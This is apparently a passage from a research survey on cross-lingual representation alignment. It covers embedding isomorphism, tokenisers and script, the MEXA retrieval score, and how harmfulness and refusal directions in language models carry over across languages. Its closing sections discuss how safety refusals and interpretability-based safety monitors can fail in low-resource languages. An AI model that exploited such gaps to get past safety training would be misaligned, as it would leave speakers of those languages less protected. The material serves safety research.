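
| Training text | Spanish / Basque | Spanish / Quechua | Spanish / Galician | Bengali / Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 / 0.466 | 0.572 / 0.066 | 0.757 / 0.689 | 0.253 / 0.101 |
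| Same size | 0.662 / 0.411 | 0.037 / 0.054 | 0.680 / 0.663 | 0.193 / 0.069 |
| Same size and topics | 0.663 / 0.420 | 0.081 / 0.060 | 0.669 / 0.671 | 0.196 / 0.065 |
| Same size and topics, dictionary forms | 0.533 / 0.404 | 0.052 / 0.041 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.152 / 0.031 |

When the Spanish data was cut to 409,000 words, the same amount as for Quechua, Spanish was as hard to align as Quechua. This shows that a shortage of data is enough to prevent a good alignment, even for a language close to English. Quechua's grammar may still make alignment harder, but both scores are so near zero that any such effect would be invisible.

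The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank from 0.291 to 0.129. Matching the data size removed 0.040 of it, matching the topics 0.008, and using dictionary forms 0.114. But using dictionary forms narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the Spanish score, from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score fell slightly. If Basque's main problem were that its many endings left too little data for each form of a word, removing the endings should have raised its score. Perhaps the vectors already shared information between forms of a word, since the training method also uses fragments of words, or perhaps the software that found the dictionary forms made too many mistakes.

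Tamil is a clearer exception. In the paper's table, its score was 40% of Bengali's with the full Wikipedias and 20% after all the controls. This contradicts the claim in the introduction that there is no substantial difference between the two languages under controlled conditions. Bengali is a distant relative of English and Tamil is unrelated to it, so language distance is a natural explanation for the remaining gap.

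These experiments showed that two English embedding spaces can match poorly, which overturned the view that a poor match is mainly a sign of linguistic difference. A poor match for a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence of linguistic distance unless the amounts of text are equal. Distance still helps explain why Basque and Tamil lag behind with equal amounts of text, and why Spanish reached 46.5% in 2018 with about as much text as Finnish. Distance and data size also interact, because a language with many word forms needs more text for each form to occur often enough.

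### The same dispute about language models

Language models also do worse on agglutinative languages than on languages such as English, and researchers disagree about why in much the same way. Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested three explanations in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* and found that the gap shrank most when the training sets were of equal size. They measured size with a correction called the byte premium, because the same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others. They concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its word structure.

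Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reject this conclusion. When Arnett and Bergen equalised the data, they also switched to models with different vocabularies and to a different set of languages, so any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. The remaining gap had a p-value of 0.077, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 but is only weak evidence that the gap has gone.

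Poelman and colleagues propose a measure of difficulty that counts how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. The more there are, the harder the next token should be to predict. In European Parliament proceedings, the average was 2.1 for English, 6.3 for Estonian and 7.1 for Finnish. The texts had the same content in every language, so a difference in the amount of text can't explain these numbers. Poelman and colleagues have not yet shown that the measure accounts for the gap between models.

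### Training spaces to match

If divergence depends partly on training, a different training method should reduce it without any new text in the language. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil to do two things at once. The usual objective, L_SG, rewards vectors that predict which words occur near each other. The researchers added a penalty, L_ISO, for differing in shape from a fixed English space:

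L = (1 − β) L_SG + β L_ISO

where β sets the weight of the penalty. With the best version of the penalty, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian, and from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil. Ali, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *GRI*, also pulled related words such as "good" and "great" together during training. On the same text they reached 20.5%, 28.0% and 19.0%.

These gains confirm that the language and the amount of text do not fully determine the shape of a space. But the penalties that produced them used thousands of known translations, so the methods added information as well as correcting a fault in training. A version of *IsoVec* without translations gained only about one percentage point for Bengali and Ukrainian. GRI's results may also be inflated because it built its network of related words partly from the English words in the test dictionary, though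 it did not use their translations.

Søgaard and colleagues changed the geometry in a much simpler way, by shortening the vectors from 300 numbers to 40. Accuracy for Estonian, Finnish and Greek rose from about zero to between 14% and 24%, while accuracy for Spanish fell from 82% to 50%. The complete failures of 2018 were therefore due partly to training settings and partly to the languages.

### Shared spelling and shared tokens

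Script affects separately trained spaces differently than it affects a multilingual model. When researchers train Greek and English vectors separately, the training never compares Greek letters with English ones, so the difference in alphabet does little to make the spaces diverge. Script matters when someone looks for a map between the spaces, because words spelled the same in both languages can serve as anchor points, which are pairs of points that the map should bring together.

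In the 2018 tests, even a crude dictionary of anchors, made up of identically spelled words, turned complete failure into partial success for English–Estonian, English–Finnish and English–Greek. Greek has its own alphabet, so its anchors were presumably numbers, names and foreign terms in Latin letters.

In a multilingual model, a shared token is a stronger anchor because it enters the model with the same vector in both languages. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, measured how much this matters by training small models on English and one other language with four versions of the vocabulary. In the first, the languages shared every token that occurs in both. In the second, they shared none, so "actor" in English and "actor" in Spanish became two unrelated tokens. In the third, they shared only the half of the overlapping tokens with the most similar meanings,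 and in the fourth, only the half with the least similar meanings.

The researchers then trained each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested each model on the same task in the other language. Random guessing is right about 33% of the time.

| Language | All tokens shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
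|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, what the model learned in English hardly transferred. For Arabic, tokens with similar meanings in both languages accounted for nearly all of the transfer, and many of these were English words that appear in Arabic text. Shared tokens can also create false matches. In the four languages more distant from English, when the only shared tokens had different meanings in the two languages, the model placed the two uses of a token closer together than it placed real equivalents.

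The languages in the table also can't be ranked simply by script, because Turkish and Swahili use the Latin alphabet but did worse than Chinese and Arabic. The last column describes an artificial case, since real models share at least digits, punctuation and foreign names between languages.

Related languages may need fewer shared tokens as anchors for some tasks. Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages*, trained a model on Hindi and its close relative Marathi. Labelling parts of speech carried over well even without shared tokens. They attribute this to the languages' similar sentence structure.

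### Script or tokeniser?

The script barrier is the difficulty of sharing knowledge between writing systems. According to *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), even multilingual models perform poorly on scripts that were rare or absent in their training data.

The largest study of the barrier is *ATLAS* by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), which covers 774 training runs. It compared models trained on two languages with models trained on one. A score of zero means that adding the second language had no effect, and a negative score means that it hurt. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. The researchers measured only 80 of the 1,444 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

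Part of this difference could come from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, so one that serves hundreds of languages has little room for each. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) therefore trained 39 models, varying the tokeniser but keeping its vocabulary size at 64,000 tokens. One tokeniser covered 419 languages and others covered 20, five or two, so the room for English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese varied. Each model used one or two of these five languages.

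The researchers measured cross-lingual alignment, which is how close together translations lie inside one model without any map. They tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval, which counts how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Tokenisers that covered fewer languages generally improved alignment in the first nine of the model's 16 layers. In later layers, alignment was already high with every tokeniser. Better tokenisation also improves a model overall, but about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained after the researchers controlled for that.

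Although alignment improved, training on English benefited the other languages no more than before. The tokenisers' average effects on this benefit differed by at most about half a percentage point. German and French gained more from English than Arabic and Chinese did under every tokeniser, so uneven vocabularies don't explain the script barrier. With only two languages in each group, the gap may still be due to some difference other than script. The study also covered only high-resource languages and measured benefit by text prediction, so it doesn't show how a better tokeniser would affect refusals in Khmer.

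### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner test because it is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and text can be converted from one to the other letter by letter. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, gave Google's Gemma models the same sentences in both alphabets and analysed the models' hidden states with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a small set of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern.

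The two versions of a Serbian sentence, written in different scripts, had no tokens in common, but the overlap between their active features was 0.58. This is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. If each version had 100 active features, about 73 would be the same. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.28, or about 44 features. Changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing the sentence in the same script did. The overlap between the two versions was 0.50 in the smallest model and 0.65 in the largest.

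Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They converted text in Hindi and other languages to Latin letters and found that it activated almost entirely different units from the original. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and overlap with English was close to zero. Larger models, with eight and nine billion parameters, showed the same separation.

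Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to one language, which are the most likely to depend on spelling, while Karne counted every active feature, including those for meaning. Serbian is also a favourable case because both of its alphabets are common in everyday writing, whereas machine-converted Hindi is probably rare in training data. A model trained on plenty of text in both scripts may therefore learn to ignore script, which would make the effect of script partly an effect of data size.

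The effect of script also depends on the layer. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. The two versions became easier to tell apart in later layers. Adding a single direction to the hidden states usually switched the script of the model's answer while largely preserving its meaning. Much of the separation in later layers may therefore reflect which script to write in rather than what the request means.

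Tools for reading a model's internal features can also work less well in some scripts than in others. A second study by Karne, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), tested automatically written descriptions of features. Features described as tracking a certain meaning missed it up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. A safety monitor that relied on such descriptions could miss harmful content even when the model represents it.

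### What the causes predict for three languages

Afrikaans is close to English and has a small Wikipedia, comparable to 13.4 million words of the Spanish one. Distance and script both predict a good match. Data size predicts a moderate loss, since Spanish scored 0.66 with 14.3 million words and 0.76 with the full Wikipedia. The loss should mostly affect rare words, which could matter for safety because harmful requests often depend on them, as with slurs and the names of drugs or chemicals.

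Japanese is distant from English but has plenty of text, so it should match English well, though with some mismatch that more text won't remove. The controlled experiments don't show how large that mismatch would be. With all the controls in place, Basque scored about a quarter lower than Spanish, but Tamil scored four fifths lower than Bengali. Because Japanese and English use different scripts, alignment should be weakest in the early layers, and a developer who measured only those layers could get an overly pessimistic result.

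Armenian is distantly related to English, has its own alphabet, and has a Wikipedia about as large as one million Spanish sentences. With that much data, common words should align well and rare ones less well. The separate script should provide few anchor points and, if the tokeniser has few Armenian tokens, cause poor alignment in the early layers. But von Rad and colleagues found that fixing this kind of misalignment brought no extra benefit from English. If refusals behave the same way, a low alignment score caused by the tokeniser would poorly predict how well safety training transfers to Armenian.

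## From separately trained spaces to languages inside one model

The isomorphism results come from embedding spaces that researchers trained separately for each language and then joined with a map. A language model learns all its languages together in the same parameters, and it answers questions in Hindi without a fitted map. Premise 2 assumes that the earlier findings also hold for such a model. This assumption is weakest for a language whose representations have the right shape but the wrong orientation.

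### A rotated copy of English

Suppose a model places two true English statements at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and two false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). From English text, it has learned to judge a statement true if the first number is positive. Now suppose the same statements in another language have the same arrangement, rotated by a quarter turn. The true statements are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the false ones are at (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The true and false statements are as far apart as in English, but the first number is now positive for one true statement and one false one. The model therefore judges only two of the four correctly, which is no better than chance.

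This language would get a perfect score on measures of isomorphism. A rotation changes no distance, angle, nearest neighbour or singular value, so relational similarity is 1, and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, eigenvector similarity and singular value gap are all 0. Near-isomorphism requires only that a good map exists between the spaces. The language is still poorly aligned with English, because cross-lingual alignment requires translations to lie close together without a map, and the cosine similarity between each statement and its translation is 0. Isomorphic spaces therefore need not be aligned, although the spaces would be isomorphic if every translation lay exactly on its English original.

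A shift can cause a similar failure. If the other language were a copy of English moved three units to the left, every first number would be negative and the model would judge every statement false. Researchers who subtract each language's average vector before comparing shapes would also miss this failure.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, measured the effect of orientation using nine small language models, each trained on a different language. Using the models' hidden states for parallel sentences, they found each sentence's nearest neighbour in another model. The nearest neighbour was the translation 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a single Procrustes rotation. They also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like relational similarity, compares the relations among sentences in one space with those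 among their translations in the other. CKA was 0.713 both before and after the rotation.

Orientation also affected the models' answers. The researchers gave the German model a prompt asking for a country's capital, but replaced its hidden state for that country with the English model's hidden state for a different one. With the rotation, the inserted country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random states. Without the rotation, the figure was below 50%, worse than for random states.

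### Joint and separate training

Joint training might prevent such mismatches. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) compared joint and separate training of word embeddings on the same parallel texts. The joint method trained each word's vector to predict the words around it and around its translation. The separate method learned each language's vectors alone, then mapped them into a shared space without a dictionary.

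| Language paired with English | Eigenvector similarity, joint (higher = less alike) | Eigenvector similarity, separate | Translation accuracy, joint | Translation accuracy, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 31.2 | 47.8 | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| German | 32.8 | 39.4 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Italian | 26.5 | 43.9 | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| Finnish | 28.9 | 115.9 | 65.2% | 26.3% |

Of the four languages, Finnish is the most distant from English, and it had about a ninth as much text as Spanish or German. It fitted English far worse than the others did when the embeddings were trained separately, but about as well when they were trained jointly. In this experiment, joint training made up for most of the effects of distance and data size.

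However, the comparison gave joint training an advantage. The joint method used information about which words translated each other in every sentence, and the mapping method did not. A language model's training text contains some translations, but usually without the matching words marked. The result therefore shows what joint training can do with this extra information, and is weaker evidence about a model trained on ordinary web pages.

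Ordinary joint training can leave a language's representations in the wrong orientation. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models to judge 1,500 statements in eight languages. A Llama model with three billion parameters distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Yet a simple linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.871 in Arabic, so the hidden states contained information that the model's output did not use.

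The researchers then corrected the hidden states at up to three layers. They subtracted the language's average vector, applied a Procrustes rotation and added the English average. This raised the Arabic AUC to 0.841 without changing the model's parameters. An unrestricted linear map fitted to the same statements gave worse results than no correction.

This Arabic result is an extreme case. Averaged over all eight models, the gap between English and the other languages was only 0.046, and none of the languages was low-resource. The researchers attribute 0.026 of the gap to weaker representations and 0.021 to errors in turning representations into output. The correction closed 75% of the gap on average, which is more than the output errors would account for, so the split is probably rough. Still, the results are evidence that the rotated copy occurs in real models.

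### Which layers share meaning

Languages are usually most alike in a model's middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared the hidden states of Llama-3-8B for questions in five languages. In the first layers, each language occupied its own region. The regions merged towards the middle and separated again near the output, where the model has to choose words in a particular language. Japanese and Korean stayed partly apart even in the middle. Both have plenty of text, so their linguistic distance from English is a more likely explanation than a shortage of data.

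This pattern doesn't depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Sharing between languages again peaked in the middle layers.

Hidden states in the middle layers still carry a lot of information about language. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated the ten directions that best described the change between languages. About halfway to two thirds of the way through each model, these directions accounted for only 24% to 46% of the difference between translations in one of the two test sets. After the researchers removed these directions, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time. So translations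 can share a good deal of meaning in the middle layers while differing in many small ways.

Low-resource languages converge less. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that hidden states for Telugu and Swahili were less similar to those for English than hidden states for high-resource languages were. Hidden states for Thai were closer to those for English on problems the model solved correctly, but the paper notes that this could simply be because the Thai and English runs reached the same answer.

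### English-like states

Several researchers have argued that models internally translate a question into something like English, work on it in that form, and translate the answer back. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn a hidden state from a middle layer into word scores. In Llama 2, the highest-scoring words were often English even when the prompt was not.

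Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that how much English appears in a model's hidden states depends on both the model and the method. Under the logit lens, Llama 2 gave English words a high probability in many layers when translating between two other languages. Aya-23, which is more multilingual, did so less, and Apertus less still. The researchers also classified the same hidden states by which language's cluster they most resembled, and generally found less English than with the logit lens. A hidden state can fall in the French cluster even when the logit lens decodes it as an English word.

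In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) used translation quality to study this question. For most language pairs, each language's alignment with English predicted the quality of translations between the two, and their alignment with each other added almost no predictive power. For seven pairs of closely related languages, the opposite was true. This is consistent with the model translating through English except when the two languages are very similar, although seven pairs is a small sample.

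If a model learned to recognise something from English text, transfer to Thai depends on whether the corresponding Thai hidden states lie where that learning applies. Whether the middle layers should count as English may not matter much for predicting transfer.

### Bilingual sentence retrieval

Bilingual sentence retrieval measures alignment without first fitting a map between the two languages. Researchers pass English sentences and their translations through the model and record one vector for each sentence at a chosen layer. They then compute the cosine similarity between each translation's vector and every English sentence's vector. Retrieval accuracy is the share of translations whose most similar English sentence is the correct one. A language whose vectors were a rotated copy of the English vectors would score badly, because no map corrects for the rotation.

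The average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations can be high just because the vectors in a language model tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. If the first number is large for every sentence, all the similarities will be high.

*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading high similarity can be. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, cosine similarity to English was close to 0.9 for all seven languages tested, including Guarani, spoken in South America, and Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in Myanmar. But Gemma's translations into English scored 35.4 from German, 3.9 from Guarani and 1.2 from Jinghpaw on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of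 translation quality.

The researchers' own measure did separate the low-resource languages from the rest. It links the tokens of a sentence into a tree by how close their hidden states are, then counts the edits needed to turn one language's tree into the other's and divides by the number of tokens in the longer sentence. But a sentence cut into twice as many tokens as its English translation would score at least 0.5 even if nothing else differed, so some of the separation may come from the tokeniser.

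Ranking largely avoids the problem of similar directions. Suppose three sentences in some language have the following cosine similarities to three English sentences, with the translations in the same order.

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The average similarity between translations is about 0.95, but only the second sentence is closest to its own translation, so retrieval accuracy is one in three. If translations in another language had a similarity of 0.80 and unrelated sentences 0.70, the average would be lower but retrieval would be perfect. A component that all the vectors share raises every similarity in a row by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which is highest.

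### MEXA

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, turned retrieval into a forecast of how well a model will perform in each language. Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between sentence i in the other language and English sentence j, at a given layer. With n sentences, the score for that layer is the share of them for which

cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

So each diagonal entry in the table must be the highest in both its row and its column. The entry for sentence 2 is the highest in its row but not in its column, because English 2 is closer to sentence 1, so the MEXA score is 0.

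The two-way test guards against hubs, which are vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many others. A hub may match its own translation only because it matches almost everything. In the separately trained spaces of Ormazabal and colleagues, just 0.12% of the English words were the nearest neighbours of 10% of the Finnish words. The test is also hard to pass by luck, since with 100 sentences, each has a 1 in 199 chance of passing if the similarities are random.

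The method represents each sentence as one vector, a weighted average of the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. Later tokens get more weight because they can draw on more of the sentence. In a three-token sentence, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The method then combines the scores from all layers by taking either their average or their maximum.

The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They computed MEXA scores from 100 sentences in FLORES-200, a collection of professionally checked translations, and separately from 103 Bible verses. They compared the scores with accuracy on Belebele, a reading test, in 116 languages other than English, and on two machine-translated exams in 33 and 31 languages. The correlation averaged 0.93 using FLORES-200 and 0.88 using the Bible, or 0.90 overall. MEXA scores also correlated more strongly with Belebele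 accuracy than raw cosine similarity did, at 0.93 against 0.77 for Gemma 1 and 0.84 against 0.65 for Llama 1.

Low-resource languages had the lowest scores. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, sentences from most languages were mixed together by meaning, while those from very low-resource languages stayed in separate clusters. How the layer scores are combined matters most for these languages. Averaging left more of them with scores near zero, while taking the highest score from any layer tended to overestimate their performance on the hardest exam.

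MEXA measures how much of a model's ability in English carries over to other languages, so predicting performance in those languages also requires a measure of its English ability. Llama 2's languages were better aligned than OLMo's, but the two models performed about equally well outside English because Llama 2 was weaker in English. If refusals carry over in the same way, a model that fails to refuse certain requests in English will also fail to refuse them in well-aligned languages.

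### Later tests and criticism

Later studies broadly confirm the correlation. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), which proposes a rival score, reran MEXA and found an average correlation of 0.91 with performance across languages. MEXA correlated less strongly, at 0.81, with how well training in one language transferred to others, which is the measure closer to safety transfer.

Al Ali and colleagues compared 27 ways of scoring alignment on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 in 44 languages. When they used retrieval and weighted tokens as MEXA does, the alignment scores correlated with Belebele accuracy at 0.90 for the base version of Qwen3, 0.96 for Ministral 3 and 0.70 for Gemma 3. They took the highest-scoring layer rather than the average, so this isn't an exact replication. Nobody has explained why the correlation is lower for Gemma 3.

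Retrieval was also less sensitive than raw cosine similarity to the method used to turn a sentence into one vector. For the base version of Qwen3, retrieval's correlation with Belebele ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across five methods, while cosine similarity's ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 across the four methods with a result. But for the chat version of Gemma 3 with MEXA's weighting, cosine similarity had the higher correlation, at 0.82 compared with 0.69 for retrieval.

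These correlations may overstate how useful the scores are. Belebele takes its passages from FLORES, so the alignment scores and the test cover the same kind of text. Much of a correlation across 116 languages could also come from the gap between high-resource and low-resource ones. A developer who already knows that low-resource languages are at risk needs to know which are most at risk, and an overall correlation doesn't show how well MEXA ranks them.

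A score for a whole language also can't show whether misalignment causes mistakes. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on individual questions. For each of 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in Italian, they copied a hidden state from a middle layer of the English run into the Italian run. At the best layer, this corrected 69% of the answers. Some of those corrections may have come from copying the answer itself, so they also tried states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41% of the questions, only the state from the matching question corrected the answer. This is good evidence that misalignment causes some failures, at least in a language the model officially supports.

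Improving alignment doesn't necessarily improve transfer. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) studied encoders, models that represent text but don't write it. It compared the parameter changes that would improve alignment with those that would improve performance on a task. In most of the comparisons for tagging parts of speech, these changes were almost perpendicular, so improving either alignment or tagging did little for the other. Similarly, von Rad and colleagues found that better tokenisation raised alignment without increasing the benefit from English.

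An alignment score also depends on the sentences used to compute it. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained with different second languages and found that two of them can align closely on 3,000 common English words while differing on 1,000 other concepts. FLORES sentences come from encyclopaedic and news-like text, so a good score on them may be weak evidence of alignment on slang for drugs or weapons.

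### What carries over to language models

The main causes of divergence still operate when languages share a model. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the older findings with modern, separately trained models. Similarity of shape increased with the amount of text, and grammatical distance was its best single predictor, with a correlation of −0.64. Inside jointly trained models, low-resource languages align worst, and Japanese and Korean stay partly separate despite having plenty of text.

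Script matters more than it did for separate spaces, but sharing an alphabet with English isn't enough for good alignment. Kargaran and colleagues found that Arabic written in Latin letters aligned worse with English than Arabic in its own script did, even in Llama 1, whose tokeniser splits Arabic script almost into single letters. How often the model has seen a language in a given script probably matters more than whether English uses that script.

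Differences in training settings are largely eliminated as a cause, because languages inside one model share a single training run. However, rare words in small languages still get too little training.

When the languages share one model, the measures need more revision than the causes. Eigenvector similarity, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, relational similarity, the singular value gap and CKA all stay the same when a space is rotated, so none of them can show that something learned in English will apply in another language. MEXA, or retrieval without first mapping one language's space onto the other's, is better for that.

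The older measures can still be informative. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) measured how much examples in one language helped a model with a task in another. CKA between the two languages correlated with this benefit much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, even though CKA can't distinguish a space from a rotated copy of it. Perhaps large rotations are uncommon inside a single model, or languages whose embeddings have similar shapes also tend to be well aligned.

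Researchers can separate the two problems by measuring retrieval twice, once on the original hidden states and once after fitting a rotation. If accuracy is low before the rotation but high after it, the model represents the meaning in a different orientation from English, and a correction like that of Ahmad and colleagues may help. If accuracy stays low, a rotation won't fix the problem, because the model either represents the language differently from English or has learned little of it.

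## How harmfulness and refusal are represented across languages

MEXA and bilingual sentence retrieval measure how well a model matches ordinary sentences across languages. Premise 3 links this matching to how clearly the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in each language. Researchers measure that distinction by comparing the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts in each language.

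### The harmfulness direction

Aziz and colleagues use the standard method, a normalised difference of means. At one layer, they average the last-token hidden states of a language's harmful prompts to get μ_H, and those of its harmless prompts to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt with hidden state h is s = h · v, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

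Suppose the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, −2). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average −0.4. A new prompt at (3, 2) scores 3.6, much closer to the harmful average's score.

Researchers can also score prompts in one language along a direction computed from another. Scoring Khmer prompts along the English direction, for example, tests whether the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English also appears in Khmer. Aziz and colleagues score low-resource languages along a direction pooled from ten high-resource ones.

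A difference of means captures anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the direction will partly measure grammar. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reduces this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so its directions may include differences in topic and style.

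### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model can answer a request it represents as harmful and refuse one it represents as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request. Hidden states at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Hidden states at the last formatting token grouped by whether the model refused.

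The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction in the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is good evidence that this direction affects the model's judgement of harm. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but this is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction may mainly make refusal words more likely.

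How much the harmfulness and refusal directions differ depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between them in Llama-3.1-8B peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. A measurement at layer 12 may therefore not distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

Multilingual studies often compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts at a formatting token and call the difference a refusal direction. This direction may combine harmfulness and refusal. It also covers only refusals of harmful requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B between the refusal direction for harmful requests and the one for requests about the model itself.

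### Measures for comparing languages

The simplest measure is the cosine between two languages' harmfulness directions, which is high if harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in much the same way in both languages.

The cosine ignores the size of the difference. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, therefore also use the differences before normalisation, r = μ_H − μ_N. Their retained component is

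(r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

which equals the cosine multiplied by the length of the other language's difference relative to the English one. If the cosine is 0.5 and the other language's difference is half as long, the retained component is 25%.

Harm may also take up several directions, perhaps one for violence and another for fraud. All the weighted sums of these directions form a subspace. The first principal angle between two subspaces U and W is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other:

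cos θ₁ = max u · w, over unit vectors u in U and w in W

An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share at least one direction, although they may differ in all the others.

The silhouette score measures separation within one language. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

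(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

The last measure is the AUC of the harmfulness score, which depends on which language supplied the direction.

### How large a cosine can arise by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

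This calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of such angles under the same assumption. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. If all the variation were spread evenly over just 100 directions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. Researchers could get a fairer baseline from the model itself by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels within each language many times and computing the cosine after each shuffle.

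Different samples of prompts give slightly different directions, so we shouldn't expect a cosine of exactly 1. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) re-estimated one refusal direction from 100 random samples and found an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference direction.

### Rotation, shift and shrinkage

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and the first is the harmfulness score along the English direction. The harmful English prompts are at (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and the harmless ones are at (−1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). The model refuses whenever the first number is above 0.

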